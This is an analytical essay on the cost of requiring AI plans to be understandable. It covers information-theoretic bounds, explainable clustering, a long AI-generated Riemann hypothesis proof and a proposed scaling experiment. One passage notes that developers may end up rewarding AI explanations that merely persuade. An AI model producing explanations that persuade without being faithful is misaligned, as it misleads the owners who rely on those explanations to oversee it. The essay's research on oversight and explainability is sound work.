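Suppose the correct outputs for some task have an average complexity of 10,000 bits and an AI's log-perplexity is 2,000 bits. Completely faithful explanations must then average at least about 8,000 bits, or 250 English words at seven bits per character. If a better AI lowers the log-perplexity to 500 bits, the minimum rises to 9,500 bits, or about 295 words. The minimum for this task can't rise above about 10,000 bits however good the AI becomes, so it keeps rising only if the AI moves on to more complex tasks.

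The inequality requires long explanations only where outputs are complicated and a good AI can still predict them, so randomness doesn't make explanations longer. A record of 10,000 coin tosses also has a complexity of about 10,000 bits, but no AI can predict it with a log-perplexity below 10,000, and "each toss is fair" fully explains the best possible predictor.

Suzuki and Wang's result concerns reproducing everything an AI might do, not seeing why a plan is good. It holds for each input separately, but even then the explanation must give the probability of every output the AI could have produced. If an AI is certain to propose a particular accelerator design, a copy of the design counts as a completely faithful explanation, though it doesn't show the owner why the machine would work. A paragraph about the magnets might satisfy the owner even though nobody could reconstruct the design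 from it. So a plan can have a short, useful explanation however complex the AI that produced it. Suzuki and Wang recommend explaining only the parts of an AI's behaviour that matter for its use, and leave the limits on partial explanations to later work.

The requirement is much harder to meet for an owner who wants to understand the whole model. Its weights are a completely faithful explanation, but even when compressed, a small model's 7 billion weights take up 28 billion bits. Suzuki and Wang calculate that a person reading day and night would get through about 4 billion bits a year, so reading the weights once would take seven years.

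A short explanation can also be useless, because Kolmogorov complexity ignores computing time. The rules of chess and a method for searching every possible game fit on a few pages. They fully describe a perfect player, so the inequality sets only a very low minimum length for explaining one. But nobody could carry out the search, so the description doesn't help anyone understand the 549-move win in the tablebase.

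*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) proves a simpler result, the *complexity gap theorem*. An explanation that is shorter than the shortest program for a model by more than a fixed constant must disagree with the model on at least one input, because otherwise the explanation would itself be a shorter program for the model. But a disagreement on one input may not matter. For example, a ten-line summary of a credit model could be wrong about a single applicant in ten million. The theorem also leaves out the model's performance and the complexity of its task, so it gives no reason to expect the loss to grow as AI improves.

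Rao's stronger bounds are less reliable. For example, according to Rao, an explanation of a table of randomly chosen yes-or-no answers will nearly always be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs unless it is almost as long as the table. But an explanation that listed 60% of the answers and left the rest to guessing would be wrong on only about 20% of the inputs.

Another bound, for functions whose output changes gradually, grows exponentially with the number of features. It comes from dividing the inputs into boxes and recording one answer for each. With ten divisions per feature, two features need 100 boxes and 23 features need 10²³. But this is the length of only one possible explanation, and a shorter one may exist. On FICO's loan data, which had 23 features, two rules came within about two percentage points of the strongest methods.

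### A cost that grows with the number of groups

Mathematicians have proved that requiring solutions to be understandable in one particular way can make them worse by a larger factor as a problem becomes more complex. Suppose a retailer sorts its customers into *k* groups and designs an offer for the typical member of each. A customer's distance from that typical member is the sum of their differences in age, spending and so on. The *k-medians* problem is to find the grouping with the smallest total distance across all customers.

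In the lowest-cost grouping, the boundaries between groups may depend on complicated combinations of all the features. An *explainable* grouping must come from a decision tree with one endpoint per group, where each question compares a single feature with a threshold, such as "Is the customer under 40?" The *price of explainability* is the cost of the best explainable grouping divided by the cost of the best grouping of any kind.

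Gupta, Pittu and colleagues (2023), in *The Price of Explainability for Clustering*, proved that this price is never more than

*1 + (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(k − 1))*

The limit is 2 for two groups, about 3.83 for ten and about 6.18 for a hundred. In some constructed cases with large *k*, every explainable grouping costs about ln *k* times as much as the best one. The worst-case ratio therefore keeps growing, but slowly, since having ten times as many groups adds only about 2.3 to it.

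The sum arises because there are many chances to misplace a customer. Gupta and colleagues analyse a method that chooses thresholds at random. For example, a customer might be a small distance *d* from the right group's typical member and a much larger distance *D* from all the others, each of which differs on its own feature. The first threshold separates the customer from the right group with a probability of about *d*/((*k* − 1)*D*). Once one of the distant groups has been split off, the probability is about *d*/((*k* − 2)*D*), and it rises to about *d*/*D* when only one distant group is left. A mistake adds about *D* to the customer's distance from its group's typical member, so the expected extra distance is *d* × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(*k* − 1)).

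The worst-case penalty grows much faster if large errors count for more, as in the *k-means* problem, which uses squared distances. There it grows at least in proportion to *k* and at most in proportion to *k* ln ln *k*, so with ten times as many groups it could be roughly ten times as high.

These are worst cases, and practice is often kinder. Fleissner, Zarvandi and Ghoshdastidar (2024), in *Explainable Clustering of Mixture Models*, cite experiments in which the price was close to 1 on several real data sets. They also prove a better guarantee for well-separated groups. If the groups are equal in size and their members thin out exponentially away from the centre, a suitable tree has a price of at most

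*1 + q / (e^(q/(2(k − 1))) − 1)*

Here *q* measures how far apart the two groups that are hardest to distinguish are on the feature where they differ most, in units of the typical spread within a group. With ten groups, the limit is 1.003 when *q* is 200 and 1.39 when *q* is 100. With a hundred groups and *q* still at 200, the limit is above 100, much worse than the general limit of 6.18. The groups therefore have to be further apart as their number grows for the guarantee to stay useful.

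The retailer could also reduce the relative loss in clustering quality by letting the tree have more endpoints than groups, which makes the explanation somewhat longer. For k-medians, this loss can't grow without limit if the number of features stays fixed. Requiring explanations people can understand can therefore lead to a greater loss as problems become more complex, but how fast the loss grows depends on which errors matter, how long the explanation may be and what kind of complexity is increasing.

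### Whether good plans compress

The gap is more likely to stay small if the best plans for harder problems still have short explanations. In *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024) studied how long a decision tree must be, counted in questions on its longest path, to copy a yes-or-no rule more and more accurately. They proved that, for a fixed rule and a suitably simple set of permitted questions, there are only three possibilities. Some rules cannot be copied beyond a certain accuracy. Others can be copied to any accuracy, but no formula limits how many questions a given accuracy will take. For the rest, one fixed number of questions is enough for every accuracy and every collection of cases.

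Suppose a machine is safe when two of its readings, plotted on a graph, fall inside a circle. Questions about only one of the readings can never describe the circle. Questions about which side of a straight line a point falls on can describe it to any accuracy, but cases closer to the edge require more lines. If the machine never operates in a narrow band outside the circle, a polygon drawn around the circle with its edges inside the band makes no mistakes. Eight sides are enough for a band one-tenth as wide as the circle's radius, and 23 for a band one-hundredth as wide.

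An AI that makes far fewer errors on the same task therefore doesn't always need a longer explanation. But the fixed number of questions could be a million, and the theorem only compares different levels of accuracy on a single rule. An AI that improves will also take on new tasks, whose rules may need far more questions.

Mathematics has produced an extreme case. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the AI model Claude. The hypothesis is a conjecture closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, which no one has read through, and that the Lean community certified it within a day. McBurnett quotes Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

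This proof may be much longer than the shortest explanation. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge first said a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted that he had made it longer as a joke. The real figure is 60,000, and he expects most of it to be unnecessary. Another mathematician, who had worked on the problem for over a decade, then released his own proof in a paper of less than 1,000 pages. If that proof is right, the AI's was at least 60 times as long as it had to be, though even 1,000 pages would be far too long for most owners.

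### Whether people and AI explainers keep up

The length of an explanation also depends on what the reader already knows. An argument that takes three pages for a specialist may take 300 for a beginner, because the beginner needs the background too. What people learn from one plan can shorten the explanation of the next. For example, the grandmasters who learned some of AlphaZero's ideas might need shorter explanations of later ones. McBurnett quotes Terence Tao's view that mathematicians should put less emphasis on being first to prove a result and more on "proof digestion", which includes finding the right proof of a result, not just the first.

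Learning of this kind can help people understand more plans, but they read no faster than before and still take years to train. A society can learn much more than one person by dividing the work among specialists. That helps an owner who only needs some trusted expert to understand each plan, but does much less for one who insists on understanding every plan personally.

Better AI may also write better explanations, since the same kind of AI that produces unreadable proofs can search for readable ones. *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (Kulkarni, 2026) describes AI agents that design algorithms and write the proofs in ordinary mathematical language, while other agents criticise them. For explainable clustering, the system found a method that always stays within Gupta and colleagues' limit without random choices, provided either the number of groups or the number of features is fixed.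 It also found a mistake in a privacy proof published in 2020, using a three-item counterexample that a person can follow.

Cheng doubts that AI explainers can solve the problem. He argues from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that a model can't fully explain itself, and says that a larger model used to explain it would need explaining too. But Gödel's theorem concerns what a formal system can prove, and a program can print a complete copy of its own code. The explainer also has to explain only a plan, not itself, and the owner doesn't need to understand the explainer if they can check its explanations.

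In practice, planning may be easier to improve than explaining. Developers can often score a plan automatically, but they must test people to find out whether an explanation worked, and they may end up rewarding explanations that merely persuade. The legibility tax suggests that training for correct answers doesn't by itself produce clear ones. If planners improve much faster than explainers, the share of good plans that people can understand will probably fall.

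### Opponents who exploit predictability

A plan that loses little today may lose more when rivals have better AI, because they will find its patterns sooner. Suppose two companies repeatedly choose between a northern and a southern market. The first wins 1 from the second if they choose differently and loses 1 to it if they choose the same. If the first company uses a simple rule that picks north 60% of the time, a rival that notices this will always go north and win 0.2 a round on average. A rival that can predict each choice will win 1 a round.

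The first company can avoid this by tossing a coin each time, a simple rule that everyone can understand and no rival can exploit, however capable its AI is. The danger therefore comes from patterns that rivals can learn by watching, not from the plan being understandable. The best plan people can follow may contain such patterns, while a more complicated plan would hide them. The gap is therefore more likely to widen in trading, war and other contests than in designing an accelerator, where nature doesn't adapt to the design.

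### An experiment that would measure the trend

Researchers could measure the trend with AI models trained in the same way, each with ten times as much computing power as the last. The tasks should have no ceiling on performance and a reliable score, such as the profit of a simulated factory. Each model would search for the best plan twice with the same search budget, once without restrictions and once for a plan that people can understand. Picking the best understandable plan from the results of a single unrestricted search would exaggerate the loss in performance.

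The readers would need a fixed amount of time and a test they couldn't pass by trusting the AI. After an hour with a plan and its explanation, they might have to predict how the plan should change if a supplier failed, or find a flaw the researchers had planted. The researchers would score the plans on simulations the models had never used, so that an unrestricted model would gain nothing by exploiting errors in its training score.

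The difference between the two scores at each model size estimates how much an owner loses by requiring understanding. Suppose this loss varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 10 points, and researchers test 400 separate tasks at each of five model sizes, each using ten times the computing power of the last. The average loss at each size would have a standard error of 10/√400, or 0.5 points. The trend would have a standard error of 0.5/√10, or about 0.16 points per tenfold increase in computing power, which is small enough to detect a loss that grew by half a point per increase.

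The researchers could then repeat the experiment, changing one condition at a time. They could keep the same explainer or let it improve with the planner, test new readers or people who had practised for months, and add a rival that studied each plan before responding. If the loss grew only when the explainer stayed the same, better explainers would be the remedy. If it grew even with the best explainers, experienced readers and no rival, that would be strong evidence that plans become harder to understand as they improve.
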